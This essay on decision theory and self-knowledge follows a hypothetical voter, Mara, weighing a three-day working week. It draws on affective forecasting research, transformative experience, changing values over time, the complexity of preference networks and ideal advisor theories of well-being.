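Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, separated three things that earlier studies had often combined: how intense people's feelings about an event are, how often they have those feelings, and their overall mood. They studied 643 students who received an exam grade and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than their frequency or their overall mood. The Christian Science Monitor's *People are bad at predicting their emotions* similarly reports that people are fairly good at predicting how intensely they will feel after an event such as a job loss, but often wrong about how long the feelings will last and how they will affect their mood.

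In *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, Dolan (2024) found that people generally overestimated how intensely they would feel after the American election. The exception was Donald Trump's supporters who held especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden. They felt more intense emotions than they had forecast. So people with strong feelings about a political outcome don't always overestimate their reactions to it.

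Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, studied more personal events. They asked people in the main hall of a university hospital to name something almost certain to happen to them in four weeks' time, such as signing for a new home or going to dinner at their mother-in-law's. People predicted how they would feel about it on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), then reported their feelings by phone within eight hours of the event. The 295 people in the analysis felt better on average than they had predicted (7.49 compared with 6.99).

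The difference was larger for unpleasant events. On a scale from bad to good, a higher score after an unpleasant event means it was less bad than people had feared, though Christophe and Hansenne describe the difference as people underestimating their feelings. For unpleasant events, the result looks much like the error Gilbert and Wilson described, even though the question was about the event itself. For pleasant events, it looks like the opposite error.

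A more recent study, *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026, *Social Psychological and Personality Science*), examines how accurately people forecast both their emotional reactions to the election and changes in their lasting psychological traits. Feelings and traits need separate tests, because someone might correctly predict that she will be miserable the morning after an election and still be wrong about whether it will make her a less trusting person. The study comes closer to what Mara needs to know, since a three-day week could affect both.

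### An ordinary Tuesday in another society

The dispute matters to Mara because daily life in a changed society would mostly involve her feelings in general rather than her feelings about the change. If the three-day week became law, she might be delighted on the day of the vote, and perhaps whenever she remembered her old job. But after a few years she would rarely think about the law, and on an ordinary day she would be thinking about things like her back pain or her daughter's homework.

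Suppose she correctly predicts that thinking about the three-day week will raise her happiness by 3 points on a 10-point scale. If she thinks about it for 5% of her waking hours, and the law raises her happiness by 0.2 points the rest of the time, her average gain is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.34 points. She is right about how she will feel about the law, but if she takes the 3 points as a forecast of how much happier her life will be, she overestimates the gain by a factor of nearly nine.

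Public events can cause strong feelings without changing everyday moods much. Stavrova (2026) reports in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* that the press compared liberal Americans' distress after the election to the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Carol Whalen and colleagues had people record their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before those attacks and again a few months after. Levine and colleagues report that the participants' everyday feelings were no different after the attacks. But when asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

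An outcome can matter greatly to people even if it has little lasting effect on their everyday mood. Levine and colleagues point out that parents who lost a child years ago may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it. Their average mood may be no worse than before, but that is no reason to let their other children play in traffic. If Mara's mother died because a ward had too few nurses, it would matter to Mara far more than her average happiness ten years later might suggest. When she considers whether to risk that, her forecast of how terrible it would be is a better guide than a forecast of her mood.

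It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to a new working week. An election or an exam grade is a single event, and people's attention soon moves on to other things. A three-day week would change what Mara did on most days, whether or not she thought about the law. She might sleep better for years without connecting this with the vote, or feel lonely on Thursdays without knowing why. The three-day week might also change what she cares about. She may therefore exaggerate the pleasure of having it and still miss effects that come from living with it. The experiments on elections and grades do not show which error would be larger.

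A method that Wilson and colleagues tried on students before an important game might help Mara. The students filled in a diary of how much time they would spend in the following days on things such as classes, meals and seeing friends. They then predicted less extreme feelings about the result, and their forecasts were more accurate, though still exaggerated. Mara could do the same for an ordinary week in February under the new law. She could fill in part of the diary from her present life and more with help from people who already work three days. But to complete it, she would have to know what her friends would do with their free days, which shops would be open, and how long she would wait to see a doctor.

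## When living in an outcome changes what one wants

Suppose Mara completes the diary and gets everything right. She foresees that after ten years of the three-day week she will be content and will no longer care about being good at her job. Today she is proud of her work, and losing that pride seems to her a real loss, though she won't miss it later. Even if she knows how she will judge her life in ten years, she still has to decide whether to go by that judgment or by the one she makes now.

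This problem arises when a value itself changes, not when someone learns that an option won't give her what she values. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes someone who wants a yellow box because she believes it contains chocolates, and who loses interest when she learns that it is empty. She still wants chocolates as much as before. Likewise, if Mara stopped wanting the three-day week because it gave her no more time with her children, her values would not have changed. The problem also differs from projection bias, because Mara's Friday tiredness passes, while a changed value may last.

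### An offer from Dracula

The philosopher L. A. Paul opens *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), a summary of her book on such changes, with Dracula offering to make you a vampire. You have already talked to his followers, who think you should obviously accept. They may be right about what being a vampire is like for them, but becoming vampires presumably changed what they want.

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and also changes what she most wants. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul argues that a childless person can't know what being a parent will be like for her, just as someone who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room can't learn from books what it is like to see red. Because what a life is like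 largely determines its value to the person living it, she also can't tell how valuable life as a parent would be to her.

To use expected utility theory, a person has to give every outcome a value, as Mara did when she gave −4 to a three-day week in which the hospitals fail. The childless person may be certain that she would become a parent if she tried, but she has no value to give to life as a parent.

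Even if someone gave her the number, having a child may change her preferences so much that she would value the same life differently before and after. According to the theory, she should maximise her utility, but she now has two utility functions and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will lose his ideals as a result. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. It would not comfort him to hear that the older man will enjoy being rich.

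It is less clear that a three-day week would transform Mara, who has had holidays and one long summer off. But Paul thinks love can transform people in small steps. A first coffee or dinner with someone changes little, yet after decades together people find that they want different things from life than they once did. A shorter week might change Mara gradually too.

### Asking people who have done it

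Some philosophers reply that people can know a good deal about such experiences in advance. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that becoming a parent may not be transformative for this person, because she had already learned what it is like from helping to raise her sibling. This answer preserves Paul's claim but limits it to fewer people.

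Others argue that people can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box: everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul objects that a person who chooses this way isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that for an important personal decision she has to assign the value herself. This is a fair objection to copying other people's enthusiasm, but it seems weaker against someone who treats their reports as evidence of how she would feel and then makes up her own mind.

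The box is an easy case because everyone agrees about it. But if Mara asks people who have tried a three-day week, some will love it and others will have gone back to five days. She has to decide how much weight to give each group. The people who have worked that way longest know the most about it, but they may also have changed the most.

Mara could turn the reports into probabilities. Suppose staying at five days is worth 5 to her. Of the people who switched to three, 70% came to value it at 8 and 30% at 2. If she is typical of them, the expected value of switching is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, and she should vote for it.

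The philosopher Sarah Moss doubts that people in Mara's position know such probabilities. Suppose half of all mothers find childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that she has a 50% chance. Similarly, perhaps only 20% of people who used to take pride in their work came to value the three-day week at 8, while the rest valued it at 2. Their expected value is then 3.2, so they should stay at five days. Mara may not know which of her traits matter, or whether anyone has counted the people who share them.

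Better evidence may come from following people through a change. According to the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds research, Paul and her collaborator Xie have been working on a survey of parents before and after a birth. They want to see whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach. But parents might feel this even about something a good description could have taught them.

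Even if Mara knew the correct probability of becoming each of several later versions of herself, she could not work out from those probabilities alone how much weight to give their values relative to her present ones.

### Two selves and one decision

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent years unable to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change his values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes that a person should decide as if for a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She gives each self a weight, multiplies that self's own utility for an outcome by the weight, and adds up the results.

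Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a man who slightly prefers to remain childless but would come to love being a parent if he adopted.

| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Later, if he doesn't adopt | 12 | 8 |

Suppose he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. Then life as a parent is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. A child-free life is worth 12 whatever the weights, because he values it at 12 both now and later. The value of 4 that he would give a child-free life as a parent doesn't count, because he would hold that view only if he adopted. So he should adopt, even though he currently prefers not to.

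Any weight above one-thirtieth on the future self gives the same answer here, so the exact weight hardly matters. It matters more for Mara. Suppose she now values the three-day week at 8 and the five-day week at 5, but after ten years of working three days she would value that life at only 3. If w is the weight on her future self, the three-day week is worth (1 − w) × 8 + w × 3 = 8 − 5w. This is more than 5 only if w is below 0.6, so she should vote for the change below that weight and against it above.

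Pettigrew gives some rules for setting the weights. A person should normally give some weight to every self except one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to the future selves whom the decision will affect most. She is allowed, but not required, to give less weight to a self in whom she hardly recognises herself. Under these rules, many people could settle on either 0.4 or 0.7.

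The calculation also assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale. Dividing all the numbers in one person's utility function by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. If we did this only for the self who has adopted, his 128 would become 12.8, life as a parent would be worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12.8 = 9.2, and the man should remain childless. Pettigrew proposes a way of matching the scales, but Paul doubts that such comparisons between selves are meaningful. She also objects that the method treats a person's future self as somebody else, when the difficulty was for the person to see that self as their own.

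The amount of detail in which we describe the outcomes can change the answer too. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. But adopting scores 0 when he separates the futures in which she is introverted from those in which she is extroverted, and tracks how the parent's values shift with what the parent learns about her. He proposes describing each outcome in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Mara would then need to include things that don't matter to her yet, and she might not think of them.

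### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after this story. The book is about adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because what they would otherwise want is out of reach.

Adaptive preferences make contentment hard to interpret. Suppose nearly everyone is happy after ten years of the three-day week. The three-day week may be a good way to live, or people may have given up wanting the careers it made impossible. The same doubt applies to the present. If Mara's colleagues say that five days suit them, they may be right, or they may have stopped wanting free time they never expected to get.

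Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city may have learned what it offers. If so, she should still prefer it when she could easily move back. If she prefers the country again as soon as she returns, her preferences were probably adapting to her circumstances. Mara could try a similar test by working three days a week for a year and then five. She couldn't test a whole society this way, and someone who had never had a demanding career might not know what she was missing.

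People can also change their values deliberately, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Ammann gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate fine cooking before she can taste what is good about it. The later Mara's contentment is better evidence for the three-day week if she spent years learning to use her free days well than if she stopped thinking about promotion when there were no promotions left.

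But an observer can be too quick to dismiss contentment as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that society offers disabled people the role of brave inspiration, so they can easily see themselves that way. It is harder for them to see themselves as people thriving in unconventional bodies. When a disabled person says her life is good, an observer who assumes she has merely adjusted may be unable to imagine her life.

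### Would the people living there endorse it?

Perhaps Mara has foreseen a world well enough to choose it only if the people living in it, including her later self, would endorse it. An advantage of this test is that it gives a say to the people who must live with the choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler apply a similar test to "nudges", small changes in how governments present choices. They ask whether people would afterwards judge themselves better off.

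Pettigrew describes a case in which endorsing a choice both before and after making it is too weak a test. A man values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he will become much less happy with his life in general, and will value life as a parent at 12 and a child-free life at 8. He would endorse adopting at both times, but would end up with a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he valued at 120. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight and his future self the rest, adopting scores 99 and remaining childless scores 120, so he should remain childless. A society could go wrong in the same way if it made its members value every way of life less, while still slightly preferring their own.

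Cheragh, a novelist in Pettigrew's book, shows how the test can be too strict. If she writes the novel she has planned for five years, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, they will stay the same and she will wish she had. She has foreseen both futures exactly, but because she would endorse neither, the test implies that she hasn't foreseen them well enough to choose. Her regret after writing the novel might even be a sign of progress, since it would come from having become a better judge of novels. People in a three-day society might similarly complain about their hours because they had learned how much they could do with a fifth free day.

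So the inhabitants' approval is useful evidence, but Mara also needs to ask how highly they value their lives and how they came to do so. Some philosophers would leave the question to an ideal advisor, an imagined Mara who knew what each of these lives was like, but the advisor would still have to weigh the lives against each other.

### Expecting to stay the same

Mara can take her future values into account only if she expects them to differ from her present ones. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that people underestimate how much they will change. They recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a popular television show.

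Quoidbach and colleagues asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate how important ten of Schwartz's values, such as security and success, were to them. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. The younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages, but remained among people over 50. A study of preferences such as favourite food, favourite music and best friend (7,130 people) found the same pattern. A study of personality (7,519 people) also found that the younger group expected less change than the older group remembered, but the gap was about the same at every age.

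Another 170 people said how much they would pay to see a favourite band. Those asked about their current favourite would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years' time, while those asked about their favourite from ten years ago would pay only $80 to see it in the coming week. The prices were hypothetical, and a band that was popular ten years ago may have got worse, but the difference is what we would expect if people overestimate how long their tastes will last.

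The psychologist and writer Christian Jarrett objected, in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memories instead of data on actual change. People might predict their future change correctly but exaggerate how much they changed in the past. The researchers had partly anticipated this by using data on 3,808 other adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, these adults scored 0.52. The study's own participants scored 0.51 for the change they remembered and 0.65 for the change they predicted, so their memories looked more accurate than their predictions. But the two groups took different tests. Scores also vary a little whenever people retake a test, which would make the actual change look larger than it was.

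The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem. Suppose Mara scores 4 out of 7 for extraversion and thinks she is equally likely to score 3 or 5 in ten years. Her best single guess is 4, so she seems to predict no change, even though she is certain her score will change by one point. The questions about preferences have a similar weakness. If each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer to every question, yet on average two of the five will change.

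One follow-up study avoids this problem. Quoidbach and colleagues simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten. People still expected less change than those ten years older reported. This study also relies on memory, and on how people interpret changing as a person. People probably underestimate how much they will change, but the evidence doesn't reliably show by how much. If Mara feels sure that she will still be proud of her work in ten years, she should be somewhat less sure.

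### When a whole society changes its values

Pettigrew cites evidence that people who emigrate come to share some of the values of their new country. After a reform, Mara's values would change along with those of the people around her, and their children would never have known life before it.

Societies' values have changed a great deal before. Until the early twentieth century, people in England attached great moral importance to whether a child's parents were married, and now they attach almost none, according to *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022). Chastity has lost much of its moral significance in the West since the 1960s. Privacy used to be mainly about physical space and is now largely about information. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Danaher (2021) writes in *Axiological Futurism* that for a very long time most societies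 regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men.

Danaher thinks people can study such changes before they happen. He wants to map the values that societies could come to hold, rather than predict which ones they will hold, so that people can plan for several possibilities. For example, a society might care a lot or a little about equal opportunities, and a lot or a little about equal outcomes, which gives four possible views of equality. He answers the objection that people can't think their way out of their own moral outlook by arguing that historians and anthropologists already learn to understand outlooks they don't share.

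A map of the values people might come to hold could be endless. Danaher mentions a world in which people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees. To limit the map, he suggests that there is a fairly stable list of things people can value, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health. Hopster objects that sustainability doesn't reduce to anything on that list, so someone relying on the list in 1950 could have missed an important change in values. He would exclude the knee-scratching world by including a possibility only if there is a positive reason to take it seriously, such as a known process that could bring it about or a similar change in the past. But neither philosopher tests his method on the past, for instance by checking whether it would have identified the sexual revolution in advance without also identifying dozens of changes that never happened.

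By Hopster's standard, Mara should take seriously the possibility that hard work will lose its moral importance after the reform. People often adapt their values to how they live, and a society can stop caring about something it once thought central to good character, as happened with chastity. Hopster also advises decision-makers to focus on the realistic changes that would do the most harm. For Mara, one such change is that people who grew up with four free days a week might see nothing admirable in working nights on a hospital ward, though patients would still need someone to do it.

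## What perfect self-knowledge would and would not reveal

Mara has been unsure of her reasons, her feelings and her future values. Suppose she knew her own preferences perfectly. Would she already know whether she wants a three-day week for everyone, or a zero-day week? That depends on how much "perfect self-knowledge" includes, and the phrase can mean two different things.

In the weaker sense, perfect self-knowledge means that Mara knows every desire she has now and how much each matters to her. If Shoemaker is right that a rational person who wants something thereby knows that she wants it, Mara already has some of this knowledge. In the stronger sense, she knows how she ranks every possible world, each described in full detail, including its hospital rotas.

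On the stronger reading, Mara knows by definition whether her love of free time scales. Her ranking is assumed to include worlds with four free days a week and worlds with seven, worlds where everyone takes them, and worlds where people have lived that way for fifty years, so she only has to look up the answer. We still don't know how she could come by such a ranking, or whether she has one. If her preferences have gaps, like those of the migrant choosing between freedom and security, there is no complete ranking for her to know.

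On the weaker reading, the answer doesn't follow. Mara's desires have formed around the lives she has compared so far, so she can know them all and still have no view on a seventh free day. She can also know several desires perfectly and not see what they imply together.

### Leisure, company and purpose

Suppose Mara cares about only three things, each of which a world either has or lacks. Leisure is worth 3 points to her, company 2 and purpose 4. Having leisure and purpose together takes away 6 points, perhaps because she feels guilty about her work on her free days and resents it on the others. If she ignored this and added up the three values, she would expect a world with all three to be the best, at 9 points, when it would be worth only 3.

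| What the world has | Sum of the separate weights | Value to Mara |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Leisure | 3 | 3 |
| Company | 2 | 2 |
| Purpose | 4 | 4 |
| Leisure and company | 5 | 5 |
| Leisure and purpose | 7 | 1 |
| Company and purpose | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 9 | 3 |

The world Mara likes best has company and purpose but no leisure. She was still right that she wants leisure, and right about how much. She would rather have it than have nothing.

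On the weaker reading, it is unclear whether she knows about the penalty of 6 for combining leisure and purpose. If her desires are only for single things, she doesn't, and she may never have had both together for long enough to notice. If her wish not to combine them counts as a further desire, she knows all four numbers and can work out the best world with simple arithmetic.

She might not find the better world by trial and error. Suppose she now has leisure and company, which together are worth 5 to her. If she adds purpose, the value drops to 3. If she gives up leisure, it drops to 2, and if she gives up company, to 3. Any one change makes things worse, so she may conclude that she is living in the best world for her. To reach the better one, she would have to give up leisure and add purpose at the same time.

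### From eight worlds to a billion

Three features make eight possible worlds, but thirty make 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Thirty features also form 435 pairs, and the features in any pair might interfere with each other as leisure and purpose do. If no part of a world's value depends on three or more features at once, Mara's 30 weights and 435 pair values determine the value of every world. She could write these 465 numbers on a few sheets of paper, but working out the value of every world, at one per second without sleeping, would take her 34 years.

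A computer could do this quickly for thirty features, but with 100 features, a computer that checked a billion worlds a second would need about 40 trillion years. Some methods are faster than checking every world, but nobody has found one that is fast in all cases. Suppose each feature is worth 1 point, some pairs clash, and each clash subtracts 2 points. The best world then has the largest possible set of features that don't clash. Finding it is the same problem as inviting as many guests as possible to a party without inviting any two who have quarrelled. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard, and most of them believe that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time.

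Many cases are easy, though. If none of the features affect each other, Mara can make thirty quick decisions, taking every feature with a positive weight and leaving the rest. If each feature interferes only with its neighbours in a chain, she can work along the chain. So even if she knows each of her desires perfectly, how quickly she finds the best world depends on how they interact.

### All else being equal

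People rarely put numbers on what they want. They say things like "A round table is better than a square one", an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. He meant that a round table is better if the price, height, wood and so on are about the same, not that any round table is better than any square one. When Mara says that three days are better than five, she probably also means with everything else unchanged.

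*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to record statements of conditional preference in a conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each feature of an outcome, a person says which other features her preference depends on and what she prefers in each case. For example, a diner may prefer fish soup to vegetable soup, and want white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup.

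We can learn little about trade-offs from statements like these. If Mara prefers three days to five, and well-staffed hospitals to badly staffed ones, then having both is best and having neither is worst. But if she can have only one, we can't tell from her two statements which she would choose. Boutilier and colleagues point out that we would need more information, such as weights.

To find the diner's best dinner, we start with the feature that depends on no other and work down, picking fish soup and then the wine that goes with it. This works whenever the dependencies don't run in a circle. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) confirms that there is then a single best outcome, and that the time needed to find it grows in proportion to the number of features.

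Comparing two outcomes can be much harder. Suppose we want to know whether the diner prefers fish soup with white wine to vegetable soup with red. We start from the vegetable soup with red wine and change one thing at a time. She prefers fish soup when the wine is red, so we swap the soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup, so we swap the wine. Each change is an improvement, so she prefers the fish soup with white wine. With many features, a proof may have to change the same feature back and forth, and the number of steps can grow exponentially. If each preference depends on at most one other feature and there are no circles, the work grows only with the square of the number of features. In more complex networks, even some without circles, comparing two outcomes is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the party problem.

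Circles are common in ordinary preferences. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes another diner, who prefers meat with red wine and red wine with meat, but also fish with white wine and white wine with fish. Mara's preferences about leisure and purpose have the same structure, because if she has either one, she would rather not have the other as well. These preferences don't determine which of the two she should choose, and she knows that purpose is better only because she also knows that 4 is more than 3.

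Some circles are worse because the statements contradict one another. Suppose Mara would like a dog if she had a garden, but would rather not have one if she had no garden. She would also like a garden if she had no dog, but would rather not have one if she had a dog, because the dog would dig it up. Each of these preferences is reasonable enough. But if she started with a garden and no dog, she would prefer to have both, then only the dog, then neither, then a garden without a dog again. Each step improves on the one before, so she would end up preferring a garden without a dog to itself.

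Mara can spot a contradiction like this when there are only two features. But Goldsmith and colleagues proved that for CP-nets in general, checking for such contradictions and comparing two outcomes are both PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists think these problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. So Mara could know every one of her conditional preferences and still have no practical way to find out whether they are consistent.

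These results concern the worst cases, and real people's preferences may be much less tangled. The results also depend on the form in which she knows her preferences. If she knows her 465 numbers, she can compare any two worlds by adding up, but may be unable to find the best one. A CP-net without circles would let her find the best world at once, though she may then be unable to compare two others. She would need to make that comparison in a referendum, which is unlikely to offer her best world.

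### Knowing everything that follows

Philosophers and economists often avoid these difficulties by assuming logical omniscience, which means that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. They usually assume it because it comes with the standard model of knowledge, rather than because they believe it. In that model, Mara knows that it is raining if it is raining in every possible world she hasn't ruled out. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so in the model she knows it automatically. If she knows the rules of chess, she also knows whether White can force a win.

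If Mara were logically omniscient and knew her 465 numbers, she would know which of the billion worlds is best and could compare any two. For worlds that differ only in those thirty features, the weaker reading would then become the stronger one, provided we count the pair values among her desires. In practice, getting from the weaker reading to the stronger one is almost all of the work.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known foundation, saw the problem with this assumption. In 1967 he remarked that someone betting on a distant digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Guessing would then be sensible. Similarly, it may be sensible for Mara to stop thinking about her preferences before she has worked out what they imply, so her ignorance of what she would prefer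 doesn't show that she is irrational.

### Small worlds

Savage also thought that nobody could make decisions by considering whole worlds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he compared two proverbs. A person who fully followed "Look before you leap" would choose one plan for her whole life, covering everything that might happen. He thought nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. A person who follows "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" can divide her life into smaller problems and decide each one within what he called a small world, a simplified description that leaves out most of the differences between real possibilities.

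In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The small world has two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten, and it leaves out who will eat the omelette.

When Mara considered the hospitals, she used a small world in which a three-day week either goes well, which is worth 1, or the hospitals fail, which is worth −4. Staying at five days is worth 0. But "goes well" covers many possibilities. The nurses might work three days like everyone else, which is what she pictured when she wrote down 1. Or the hospitals might cope because the nurses still work five, which she would find so unfair that she would give it −1. If these are equally likely, "goes well" is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the change is worth −4q, where q is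 the chance that the hospitals fail. Before, she was willing to accept a risk of up to 20%, but now she should vote against the change if there is any risk.

Her preferences are the same in both calculations, but the first description was too coarse to show them. Savage had no general rule for telling when a small world is detailed enough and thought it was a matter of judgment and experience. A person who knew her whole ranking wouldn't need small worlds, but someone who knows only her present desires has to decide which differences to write down.

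### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Mara can add detail to a possibility she has already considered, but not to one that has never occurred to her. Never having thought of an outcome is different from thinking it unlikely. If she thinks a hospital fire is very unlikely, she can still give it a small probability and a value, which she can't do for an outcome she has never conceived of.

Standard models of knowledge, which use a fixed list of possible states, have little room for this kind of ignorance. In 1998, the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that such models can't represent a person's unawareness of something in any interesting sense. Later work allows the list to grow. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when someone discovers a new possibility, she should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Suppose Mara thinks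 there is an 80% chance that the hospitals will cope and a 20% chance that they will fail. She then learns that they might cope by recruiting so many nurses from abroad that other countries' hospitals fail instead. If she gives this a 10% chance, the others fall to 72% and 18%. She can use the rule to adjust her probabilities, but not to work out how bad the new outcome would be.

People may be able to work out what they would want in situations they have never faced from what they already care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) examines how a machine could learn what people value when they will never have a chance to show most of it. De Font-Reaulx has never met a cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron, but he is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten things that nearly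 everyone values, such as health. People can also predict that others would hate a catastrophe that has never happened, because it would destroy things those others already care about.

De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. Mara can therefore value things she has never thought of. The definition is useful, but it means she has valuations she can't yet report. If perfect self-knowledge includes those valuations, it is much closer to the stronger reading.

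His method works best when a new outcome matters only because of old values. In 1900, someone who wanted her children to live could have worked out that she would hate a nuclear war. It would have been harder for her to predict her view of sustainability, if Hopster is right that it doesn't reduce to any older value. People in a three-day society might come to care about something that has no name yet, and Mara couldn't derive it from her present desires.

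### What a ranking leaves out

Mara could rank every outcome and still not know what her vote would cause. She can be certain that she ranks a three-day week with well-staffed hospitals first and one with failing hospitals last, yet not know which she would be voting for. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish a person's preferences over outcomes from the outcomes that the person's actions can produce.

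On the weaker reading, beliefs about causes also affect what Mara knows about herself, because many of her desires depend on them. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. If she has no other reason to want it, its value to her is the difference she expects it to make:

value of the vaccination = (value if vaccinated) − (value if not vaccinated)

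Suppose a woman values having the flu at −10 and staying well at 0. She thinks vaccination would lower her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, so it is worth −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 to her. If it would really lower the risk only to 15%, it is worth −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5. When she says that she wants the vaccination and gives it a weight of 1.5, she describes her desire correctly. But that weight depends on a false belief about the vaccine, and she can't find the mistake by examining her desire.

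Similarly, if Mara wants the three-day week mainly because she thinks it would give her time with her children, how strongly she wants it depends partly on her beliefs about school hours. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what others should do in such a case. If someone smokes because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, should they help him get what he wants, or what he would want if he knew the truth?

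### An advisor who has seen everything

Many philosophers have thought that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the truth. Loeb (1995) gives everyday cases in which information seems to improve a desire. In one, he wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In another, he wants to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard until he learns that lifeguards earn less than philosophers.

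*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) adds cases in which people want something that would not benefit them, or don't want something that would. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though they would make each other unhappy. Someone has no wish to try pineapple, though he would love it. The tradition goes back to Henry Sidgwick and to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who know two pleasures well are the best judges of which is better.

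In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. If Mara's wish for the three-day week faded whenever she vividly imagined the hospital wards, it would fail his test.

A fully informed Mara wouldn't want to read a newspaper, since she would already know what was in it, but that doesn't mean the real Mara shouldn't read one. Peter Railton therefore asks instead what the informed version would want the *real* person to want. He describes this version as "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls views of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views.

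On these views, Mara could know all her present desires perfectly and still not know what is good for her, because she doesn't know what her advisor knows. The advisor also seems to solve the problem of comparing very different lives. As Rosati describes it, the advisor surveys all of them, knowing what it would be like to live each one, and comes to prefer one, or several equally.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because a single mind could not know what every possible life would be like. In one of his examples, the advisor is supposed to know what each of a person's many possible first kisses would have been like. But once she has experienced one of them, she can't experience another as a first kiss. The order of the lives matters in the same way. The three-day week will feel like a release if she lives through it after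 a long life in an office, but normal if she lives through it first.

Perhaps the advisor could forget each life before she starts the next and get all her memories back at the end. Then she would experience every first kiss as a first. But she would still have to compare them afterwards, as someone who remembers thousands of kisses, and they may all seem somewhat alike to her.

Rosati also objects that people understand a life partly through their own character. To know what a monk's life is like, the advisor would have to find silence as fulfilling as the monk does, and to know a comedian's life, she would have to long for an audience. She can't do both at once, and if she judges the lives from a third point of view, we may wonder why her judgment should have authority for Mara. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related argument that the limits these theories remove are fundamental to how people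 come to value things. Mara, for example, loves free time partly because she has so little of it, and an advisor with time to live through every possible life might not see its appeal.

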